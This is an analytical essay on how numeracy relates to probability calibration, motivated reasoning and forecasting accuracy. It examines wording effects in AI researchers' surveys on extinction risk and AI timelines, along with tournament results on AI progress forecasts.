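Winman and colleagues tested whether more numerate people estimate probabilities more accurately when none are given to them. They wrote to 2,000 randomly selected people aged 20 to 60 in and around Uppsala, a Swedish university town, leaving out the areas where most students live. Of the 332 who replied, 213 took part. Women were overrepresented (62%), but education and income were close to the national figures, so the group was more varied than the students in many of the framing and betting experiments.

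Participants judged whether each of 100 geographical statements, such as that France has a larger area than Costa Rica, was true, and gave their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The experimenters drew the statements at random from a database of countries to avoid favouring trick questions. Participants also judged 50 statements that joined two of the originals with "and". Their numeracy score was the average of three tests: the Lipkus scale, a version of the Berlin test and the Subjective Numeracy Scale. The last of these measures how good people think they are with numbers, so a third of the score reflects self-assessment rather than objective numeracy.

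On average, participants were 70% confident and right 67% of the time, so they were overconfident by 3 percentage points. The table shows how numeracy was related to overconfidence and four other measures. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and the proportion of correct answers at each confidence level. Non-linearity is the part of that error that arises because the proportion correct doesn't rise in a straight line with confidence. Resolution is how much the proportion correct differs between confidence levels, so someone who is right equally often whether she says 60% or 90% has none. The last column adjusts for age, gender and scores on pattern puzzles. Except for conjunction errors, it also adjusts for the number of questions people got right.

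| Measure | Correlation with numeracy | Standardised effect of numeracy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Calibration error | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Non-linearity | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| Resolution | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Conjunction errors | −0.21 | −0.26 |

More numerate people did better on every measure. Only the less numerate half of the sample was clearly overconfident. The relationships were modest, however. Numeracy's correlation with overconfidence was −0.33, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation. The relationship was weakest for resolution, where the adjusted effect was barely significant (p = 0.043). Numeracy seems to have helped people choose a suitable number for their confidence more than it helped them tell what they knew from what they were guessing.

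The advantage also depended on the form of the question. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their 100 answers were right. Their average estimate was 51, well below the true figure of 67 and below what their own confidence ratings implied. Some people may not have realised that guessing alone would get about 50 right. Numeracy did not significantly predict this error, so people who were well calibrated in percentages were not clearly better at judging the same performance as a count.

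### Overconfidence or a misused scale?

Winman and colleagues suggest that less numerate people perceive the probability scale unevenly, with the numbers in the middle bunched together and those near the ends spread apart. This could make someone look overconfident even if they don't believe anything too strongly. Their formula is equivalent to the one for decision weights with d set to 1.

If g is 0.5, a stated 80% feels like 67%, so a person who feels 67% sure of an answer will say 80%. If her feeling is accurate, she will be right 67% of the time, and the experimenter will record 13 points of overconfidence, even though her only mistake was in putting the feeling into numbers.

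The Uppsala results fit this account. Less numerate participants had flatter and more curved calibration curves, although the evidence for the extra curvature was weak (p = 0.047). Differences in geographical knowledge don't explain the link between numeracy and non-linearity, which remained after adjusting for the number of correct answers. But the experimenters inferred how people perceived the scale from the pattern of their answers, and careless answers from less numerate people could produce part of that pattern, as in the insurance experiments. Someone who picked confidence levels at random would have a flat calibration curve and an average confidence of 75%, which is 8 points above the 67% of answers that participants got right.

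For small probabilities, an uneven scale has opposite effects on reading and producing numbers. With g at 0.5, a person who reads 10% treats it as 25%, which is why people in the insurance experiments seemed to overweight small risks. When she produces a number, she says 10% if she feels 25% sure that something will happen, and 1% if she feels 9% sure. On this account, people with a poor grasp of the scale would overreact to the small probabilities they are given and understate those they produce. Winman and colleagues could not test this, because their confidence scale started at 50%.

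### Two facts joined by "and"

Numeracy made less difference to coherence. Participants rated a joint statement as more probable than at least one of its parts in 50% of cases, and the most numerate made this error only slightly less often. Random answers would produce the error about 60% of the time, so participants did little better than chance.

This is probably because people average the probabilities of the two parts when they should multiply them. If someone is 90% sure of one fact and 60% sure of an unrelated one, she should be 54% sure that both are true. Averaging gives 75%, which is higher than her probability for the second fact alone. Many of the numerate participants could presumably have multiplied 0.9 by 0.6, but the word "and" probably didn't prompt them to do it.

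No experiment described here shows that making people more numerate makes their probability estimates more accurate. Training in arithmetic may make estimates slightly more coherent, but Chesney and colleagues did not compare their participants' estimates of the risk of theft with the number of actual thefts. The Uppsala study compared confidence with the facts, but it observed existing differences in numeracy and did not try to change them.

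### Numeracy in forecasting tournaments

Forecasters have to judge events whose outcomes, unlike geographical facts, can't be looked up yet. Researchers study this skill in tournaments, where many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

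*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a forecasting tournament on world politics as part of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme at the University of Pennsylvania. Over two years, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others, so accuracy was not mostly luck. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded thinking.

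Numeracy is only one part of cognitive ability, and later work doesn't separate the two clearly. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used two seasons of a tournament to compare traits measured before people made any forecasts, and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a 2021 talk by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, lists general intelligence and numerical reasoning together as a single predictor. In Uppsala, numeracy correlated at 0.46 with scores on pattern puzzles, so when numerate people do well in a tournament, it may be partly because of their general reasoning.

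The tournament results could also understate the value of numeracy. Mellers and colleagues' participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and probably in numeracy. If nearly everyone in a tournament can handle percentages, differences in that skill can't explain much about who wins, even if forecasting well requires it.

The same talk lists two other predictors of accuracy besides good calibration and coherence. One is revising forecasts in small steps, as the forecaster did who moved from 10% to 18% when a minister resigned. A jump to 60% would have needed far stronger evidence. Numeracy may help people judge how much a piece of news should change their forecasts, but they also have to keep following the news. The other predictor is past accuracy, which Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho describe as the best one, a conclusion they repeat in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*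 (2023).

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy so well partly because it reflects everything that makes a forecaster good, including knowledge, effort and whatever numeracy contributes. Numeracy scores would therefore probably add little when choosing between forecasters with long records, though they are more useful when there are no records to compare.

Researchers have recently tried to find a quicker way to identify accurate forecasters than by their track records. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, which is remarkably high for a psychological test and needs confirmation in new groups of forecasters. The figure covers a whole set of tasks, so it doesn't show how much numeracy contributes. A newsletter article with the same title emphasises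 the tasks that involve extending patterns, reasoning about probabilities and applying decision rules, and argues that forecasting takes more than fluid intelligence and numerical reasoning.

### When the evidence is political

A forecaster who is good with evidence might use her skill to defend what she already believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this by showing 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. Some read about a new cream for skin rashes and saw the four counts in this table, without the percentages.

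| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. The correct method is to compare the proportion of each group that got better, as *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains using the same table. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who didn't use it, so users were less likely to get better. Two quicker comparisons wrongly suggest that the cream works. About three times as many users got better as got worse, and more users than non-users got better, because far more people used the cream. Other participants saw the same counts with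 the column headings swapped, which made the opposite answer correct.

The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun laws. The rows separated cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public from cities that had not, and the columns separated cities where crime fell from cities where it rose. If crime fell in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban and in 107 of the 128 without one, bans appear to make crime worse, as a conservative would expect. With the headings swapped, bans appear to reduce crime, as a liberal would expect.

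Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, 75% of the top tenth in numeracy answered correctly, and political views made no meaningful difference. In the gun versions, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much people's politics affected their answers about guns, and found a larger effect among more numerate people. Among people who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points.

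Kahan and colleagues explain their result by proposing that people check a quick answer mainly when they don't like it. A numerate liberal whose first impression is that bans increase crime looks again, compares the proportions and finds the mistake. If her first impression is that bans reduce crime, she is satisfied and stops. A less numerate liberal may be just as unhappy with the unwelcome answer but less able to find the mistake.

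Numerate people did better than others when the data supported their side and about the same when it didn't, so the gap widened without numeracy making people less accurate. The estimated increase in the gap was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could be as small as 4. Only about 110 people were in the top tenth, which leaves perhaps 14 liberals and 14 conservatives for each version of the gun table.

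### Did the result replicate?

Connor and colleagues list four earlier attempts to reproduce the finding and count all four as successful. These include a direct replication with 1,596 people, although two of the original researchers ran it, and an Australian experiment on climate change with 504 people. Connor and colleagues' own experiment, on immigration policy, had 746 participants, most of them British. People's political outlook again affected how they read the data, but Connor and colleagues found no evidence that the most numerate were more divided. They had planned for 1,600 participants, so they could easily have missed a difference. They also asked participants to research the topic critically before seeing the table, which may have changed how people approached it.

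*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce the original finding, according to *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which shares some of its authors. Strömbäck and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Lind and colleagues in which numeracy protected people against reading data in line with their politics.

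Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, changed the design to measure each person's bias. Their British participants, 556 in one study and 1,198 in another, each saw two invented sets of results. One showed that stricter regulations reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and the other that they increased emissions by a matching amount. Participants rated what each set showed on a scale from 1 (an increase) to 6 (a decrease).

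An unbiased person might answer 5 for the favourable results and 2 for the unfavourable ones, which are equally far from the middle of the scale. Someone who answers 6 and 3 has leaned towards regulation both times and gets a bias score of +2. People who supported regulation leaned only slightly that way, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.11 between attitudes and bias scores. The first study was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed this relationship. The second, larger and preregistered, found no sign that it did (p = 0.907).

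More numerate people did have smaller bias scores, regardless of the direction of the bias, and they were more often right about what each set of results showed. The correlations were again small, between 0.12 and 0.23 in size. Numeracy helped people see that the two sets of results supported opposite conclusions, whatever they thought about regulation.

A bias this weak leaves little room for numeracy to strengthen it, so the climate studies are not a strong test of Kahan and colleagues' claim. However, Hutmacher and colleagues describe an earlier study of mask mandates with the same design. The correlation between attitude and bias was 0.34 in that study, and numeracy didn't strengthen the bias there either. Hutmacher and colleagues' participants also saw both sets of results, which may have made them more careful than Kahan and colleagues' participants, who saw only one.

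Good evidence shows that people read data partly in line with their opinions, and that numeracy doesn't reliably prevent this. Whether numeracy makes the bias worse is now doubtful, because the more recent and better controlled tests mostly didn't show that effect. Even in the original experiment, the most numerate people gave the right answer about guns more than half the time.

### Rare events without feedback

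These results come from questions with known answers, and few of them involved small probabilities. In Uppsala, half of the single statements were true, and participants could not give a confidence below 50%. Tournament forecasters found out within two years whether they had been right, and could learn from it. Someone estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened has no such feedback, and no record that would show others whether to trust her.

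Even a good tournament record is weak evidence of how well a forecaster handles small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1%, forecasting 5% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, the square of the 4-point error. Forecasting 30% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.04, or 25 times as much. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament while routinely overstating small risks by a factor of five.

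Researchers also need many events to detect such an error. If 20 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that none will. If each really has a 5% chance, there is still a 36% chance that none will. Researchers need about 100 events to distinguish the two clearly, since the chance that none will happen is then 37% if each has a 1% chance and less than 1% if each has a 5% chance. They cannot collect 100 comparable cases of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

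Coherence is easier to check, and numeracy could help with it. Forecasters often break an unprecedented event into steps that would all have to happen. If each of five steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 17%. Someone who averages the steps, as the Uppsala participants seem to have done with pairs of facts, will say 70%. A numerate forecaster is somewhat more likely to avoid this mistake, but she still has to judge the chance of each step, and small errors compound. With 60% for every step the answer falls to 8%, and with 80% it rises to 33%.

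## Do AI researchers' extinction percentages change with the wording of the question?

Researchers can check whether extinction percentages are consistent with each other when the question changes, but nobody can yet compare them with outcomes. The most useful data come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

A true reframing describes the same thing in different words, such as "74% correct" and "26% incorrect", so the answers should agree. Many pairs of survey questions look like reframings but are about slightly different events, so different answers may be sensible. Even then, one answer should sometimes be larger than the other as a matter of logic.

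### Three questions about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. These respondents made up 15% of the people the survey reached.

Most respondents received one of three extinction questions at random. The broad question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Another asked how likely either outcome was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The third was the broad question limited to the next 100 years. None asked how likely humanity was to survive, which would have been the closest equivalent to the exam experiment.

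| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The broad event must be at least as likely as either of the narrower ones. Extinction at any time includes extinction within 100 years. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Terrorists could also use AI to design a virus, for example.

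The answers about the next 100 years are consistent with this rule. Taken at face value, the means imply that about nine-tenths of the risk falls in the next century. One commenter in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies further away. The 1.8-point difference between the means is small enough to be due to chance.

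The answers about loss of control break the rule, because their mean was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the broad wording. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 surveys. The 2022 survey had a similar gap (20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the broad wording), but with only about 150 people per question, it could have been due to chance.

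The medians make the gap between wordings look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or more. In 2023, 51% answered 10% or more when the question was about loss of control, while 41% to 50% did for each of the other wordings.

### What separate groups can show

Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. But assignment was random, so the groups should have held similar views. If everyone would give loss of control a probability no higher than AI-caused extinction as a whole, the mean and median for the group asked about loss of control should be no higher either, apart from chance. Some of these researchers would therefore probably have given incoherent answers if they had been asked both questions on different days. We can't tell how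 many from the means, because the same difference would arise if everyone gave loss of control about three points more or if one researcher in 20 gave it 64 points more.

A group's average answers can also be coherent when some of its members' answers are not. The probability of extinction at any time can't be lower than the probability of extinction within 100 years. Suppose half of a group would say 10% for extinction at any time and 20% for extinction within 100 years, while the other half would say 30% and 5%. The means are 20% and 12.5%, which are coherent even though the first half's answers are not.

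The test also depends on how people read the questions. Some may have taken the wording about control to mean "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of extinction if that happens, would then answer 50%, although her probability that both happen is 15%. Her views would be coherent, but she would have misunderstood the question.

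If respondents read the question as Grace and colleagues intended, the explanation may be the same as for the error people make about Linda the bank teller. Extinction through losing control of AI is a specific story, which may be easier to imagine than "AI advances" causing extinction in some unstated way. Numeracy gave little protection against this kind of error in the Uppsala experiment.

### The same question a year later

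AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the median answer to the broad wording was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean had risen by only about two points, so it would be misleading to say that researchers' estimates had doubled. Across all three wordings, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of these answers, 51% were at least 10%, and 26% were at least 25%.

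The broad question was worded the same way as before, so wording cannot explain the rise. Researchers may have become more worried, or different people may have replied. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts sampled from. The article doesn't give separate results for loss of control, so we can't tell from it whether those answers broke the rule again.

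Differences between surveys are even harder to attribute to wording when the respondents come from different populations. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the broad question. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the AI researchers' 5% in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, answered more than two years later, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. Any of these differences could have contributed to the higher median, as could the word "unimpeded", which was added to the question.

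### Extinction as one outcome among five

Nearly all of the 2023 respondents also answered a more general question. They assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

The "extremely bad" outcome had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, while the same people's answers to the three extinction questions had a combined mean of about 16.6%. If anything, we would expect the "extremely bad" figure to be higher, because it covers more than extinction and is conditional on AI surpassing humans at everything, which seems to make extinction more likely. The answers could still be consistent if some respondents thought that a permanent loss of human power would not be extremely bad.

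The format of the question may explain more of the gap. A respondent who gives extinction 40% in the general question has only 60% left for the four other outcomes it lists. The direct questions mention no other outcome. The share of people who gave at least 10% was only slightly lower in the general question (38%, compared with 41% to 51%), so the format seems to have mainly reduced the highest answers.

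The choice of question also affects whether researchers seem to be growing more worried. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9% on the general question but rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the broad extinction question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome when 373 machine learning researchers answered a similar general question in 2019. However, most of those researchers read a less demanding definition of advanced AI, so the median's later rise to 5% may not be entirely due to a change of opinion.

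Some changes of wording made no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some respondents they added an example about reducing bias in AI models to the definition of that research. The two groups gave almost the same answers (p = 0.564).

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The survey's clearest example of the same question worded in two ways is about dates. Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be feasible. Half of the respondents received fixed-year questions, such as how likely this was within 20 years. The others received fixed-probability questions, such as how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance.

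Answers to both forms are points on the same curve of probability over time. Someone who expects a 50% chance within 17 years must give at least 50% for 20 years. Yet the 50% point was 17 years away for the fixed-probability group and 34 years away for the fixed-year group. The survey's headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. The fixed-probability form alone would have given about 2040, and the fixed-year form alone about 2057.

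Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect, with timelines 57% shorter when people named years for given probabilities. That would turn a 30-year forecast into one of about 13 years. AI researchers' forecasts evidently depend on wording despite their quantitative training, just as accountants' choices showed framing effects despite theirs. Neither survey measured numeracy, so the results don't show whether more numerate researchers were less affected.

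In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put both forms of question to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found that the date at which the probability reached 50% did not differ significantly between the two forms (p = 0.882).

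The unfitted answers are less reassuring because they differ with the wording. Researchers' median answer was a 70% chance by 2100 when the question fixed the year, and a 90% chance by 2100 when it fixed the probability. The public's answers were 60% by 2100 and 90% by 2075, respectively.

Part of this gap arose because the fixed-probability questions didn't let people answer "never". Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience cannot truthfully name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have it. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about "never" directly, the public's median answer was 25% and the researchers' was 10%. The missing option therefore probably distorted the public's answers more, so the public's larger gap is poor evidence that they were more susceptible to framing.

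Date questions also allow a check on individuals, because each person gave several probabilities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 respondents, or 7%, gave at least one incoherent set of answers, in which they rated an event less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. Some may have misread the question as asking about separate periods. Seven gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as they would if they had divided the whole chance among the periods. Grace and colleagues removed the faulty answers, so the published forecasts are somewhat more coherent than the original answers.

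### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap in the 2023 survey came from changing the milestone. Some respondents forecast full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2116, which was 69 years later than the forecasts for machines that could do every task.

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, so a 69-year delay makes no sense. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as a framing effect, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That is a far easier milestone than the one Grace and colleagues defined,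 and a long gap between it and full automation would be reasonable.

Grace and colleagues are more cautious. They think the gap would be a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event, but they list other differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Before the question about full automation, they had to forecast the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a robot surgeon may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. They may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although the instructions were to consider only whether automation was feasible.

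The survey therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from wording alone, but a question's details can clearly move a forecast by decades, even among people who know the technology well. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions and reporting that the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations. This avoids choosing the more dramatic date, but it makes the difference between the answers to two questions look like one very uncertain forecast. Averaging the answers to the three extinction questions would have the same effect, although those answers differ far less.

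### One in how many?

All of these extinction estimates were percentages. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of wording on estimates of AI risk in an experiment where people answered in odds instead.

They first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. The median was 2% for AI causing human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw the odds of ten events, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

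The estimate for AI had fallen from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In both sets of medians, AI-caused extinction is less likely than extinction from any cause, so we can't use coherence to decide which set to believe.

The event and deadline were the same in both surveys, so this is closer to a true reframing than the questions about tasks and occupations. But the examples also gave people information. A graduate who had said 2% might realise that she had rated AI-caused extinction 6,000 times as likely as death by lightning, and sensibly lower her estimate. She might just as well have chosen a long number because the examples contained long numbers. Percentages can instead push estimates up, because someone who means "very unlikely" will often write 1% or 2% and rarely 0.000003%.

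Karger and colleagues changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Showing the same examples as percentages would help separate them. If estimates still fell to one in millions, the examples would be responsible, not the "1 in X" format.

The experiment tested only the public. Neither the specialists and experienced forecasters in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament nor the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered on the small-odds scale. The institute later listed better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among its research plans, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

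Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen with AI researchers, but suggest that the researchers' expertise and quantitative training could reduce the effect. A numerate person is more likely to notice that 5% and 1 in 20 are the same probability. Grace and colleagues also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher percentages, and infer that further examples would not make respondents give radically lower ones.

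That inference is weak. People who already consider AI dangerous may spend more time thinking about it, and someone can think about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of lightning. It is reasonable to expect a smaller effect among researchers, but even a much smaller one could be very large. If their median of 5% fell by a factor of 1,000, a 600th of the public's drop, it would become 1 in 20,000.

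## Can the accuracy of those percentages, or the worry in them, be measured?

Researchers could give the same extinction percentage however the question is worded and still all be wrong. To check, someone would have to compare their percentages with what happened, which nobody could do if AI had caused human extinction.

This is worse than a long wait for the results, because any score that people can collect will favour low numbers. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of extinction is p but states the number q. The penalty she should expect under the Brier score is

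p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by saying what she believes. But the first half of the formula covers the case in which humans die out, when nobody can penalise her. The second half, which covers the case in which they survive, is smallest when q is 0, whatever she believes, so any prize that was awarded would go to whoever had said 0%.

Watching the early years doesn't help much either. Suppose one researcher gives extinction by 2100 a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, and both think the yearly risk is constant. The first should give humanity about a 91% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the second about 99.9%. Ten years of survival would therefore favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

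Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether a person's probabilities are coherent, as the AI Impacts questions allow. They can also check whether different groups agree and how accurately the same people forecast questions that resolve sooner.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, with questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had very accurate forecasting records, and 89 experts. The experts worked in fields relevant to humanity's survival. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

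Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts' median is about eight times as high, and debate between the groups did little to narrow the gap. A gap this large means at least one median is far from the best estimate. Agreement would not have proved the groups right, though, since they could have shared a mistake.

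Numeracy probably doesn't explain the gap. Both groups are likely to be good with numbers, and the college graduates who later answered the institute's percentage question gave a median of 2%, between the two groups' medians. To find out what did explain the gap, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

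By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Some were about AI, including questions about language models' scores on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

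| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why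 the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

The institute then tested whether people who did better on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A weak relationship could still exist. If all 169 participants had usable scores, the margin of error on each correlation would be about 0.15 either way. Luck also affects a score based on 38 questions, which makes real relationships look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and extinction estimates would appear as 0.15. But nothing in the data favours either the 3% or the 0.38%.

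The resolved questions may also have favored forecasters who habitually expect no change. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not occur. Someone who always expects no change will do well over three years and will also give extinction a low probability, but her record doesn't show that she has thought about extinction.

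### The expert panel's forecasts of AI progress

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others for new forecasts every month. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

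The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, three in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Still, the median expert had expected models to take five years to reach that score.

The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

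Some forecasts of AI have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey in which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but this miss was an exception. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a wider range of predictions and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd belongs to the panel and includes his own mistakes.

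One of his examples comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet validated the result.

These misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because progress on one test usually comes with progress on others. If the four results in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If general progress in AI could produce all four at once, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some specialists see the underestimates since 2022 as one large correlated failure of this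 kind. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened before works badly for AI.

If the second group is right, the superforecasters' low extinction estimates may also be suspect, since there are no past human extinctions to count. But the method could fail on test scores, which were rising steeply, and still work for extinction, which has no trend.

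Underestimating AI progress also doesn't imply underestimating the chance of extinction by the same factor. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Suppose an expert thinks that such AI has an 80% chance of arriving, that it would then have a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that no lesser AI could. Her extinction estimate is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. If she became certain that such AI would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 5%. Faster progress would have a larger effect if it left less time to make AI safe, because the 5% itself would then rise, but none of the benchmark forecasts tests that number.

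### Replacing an outcome with a vote

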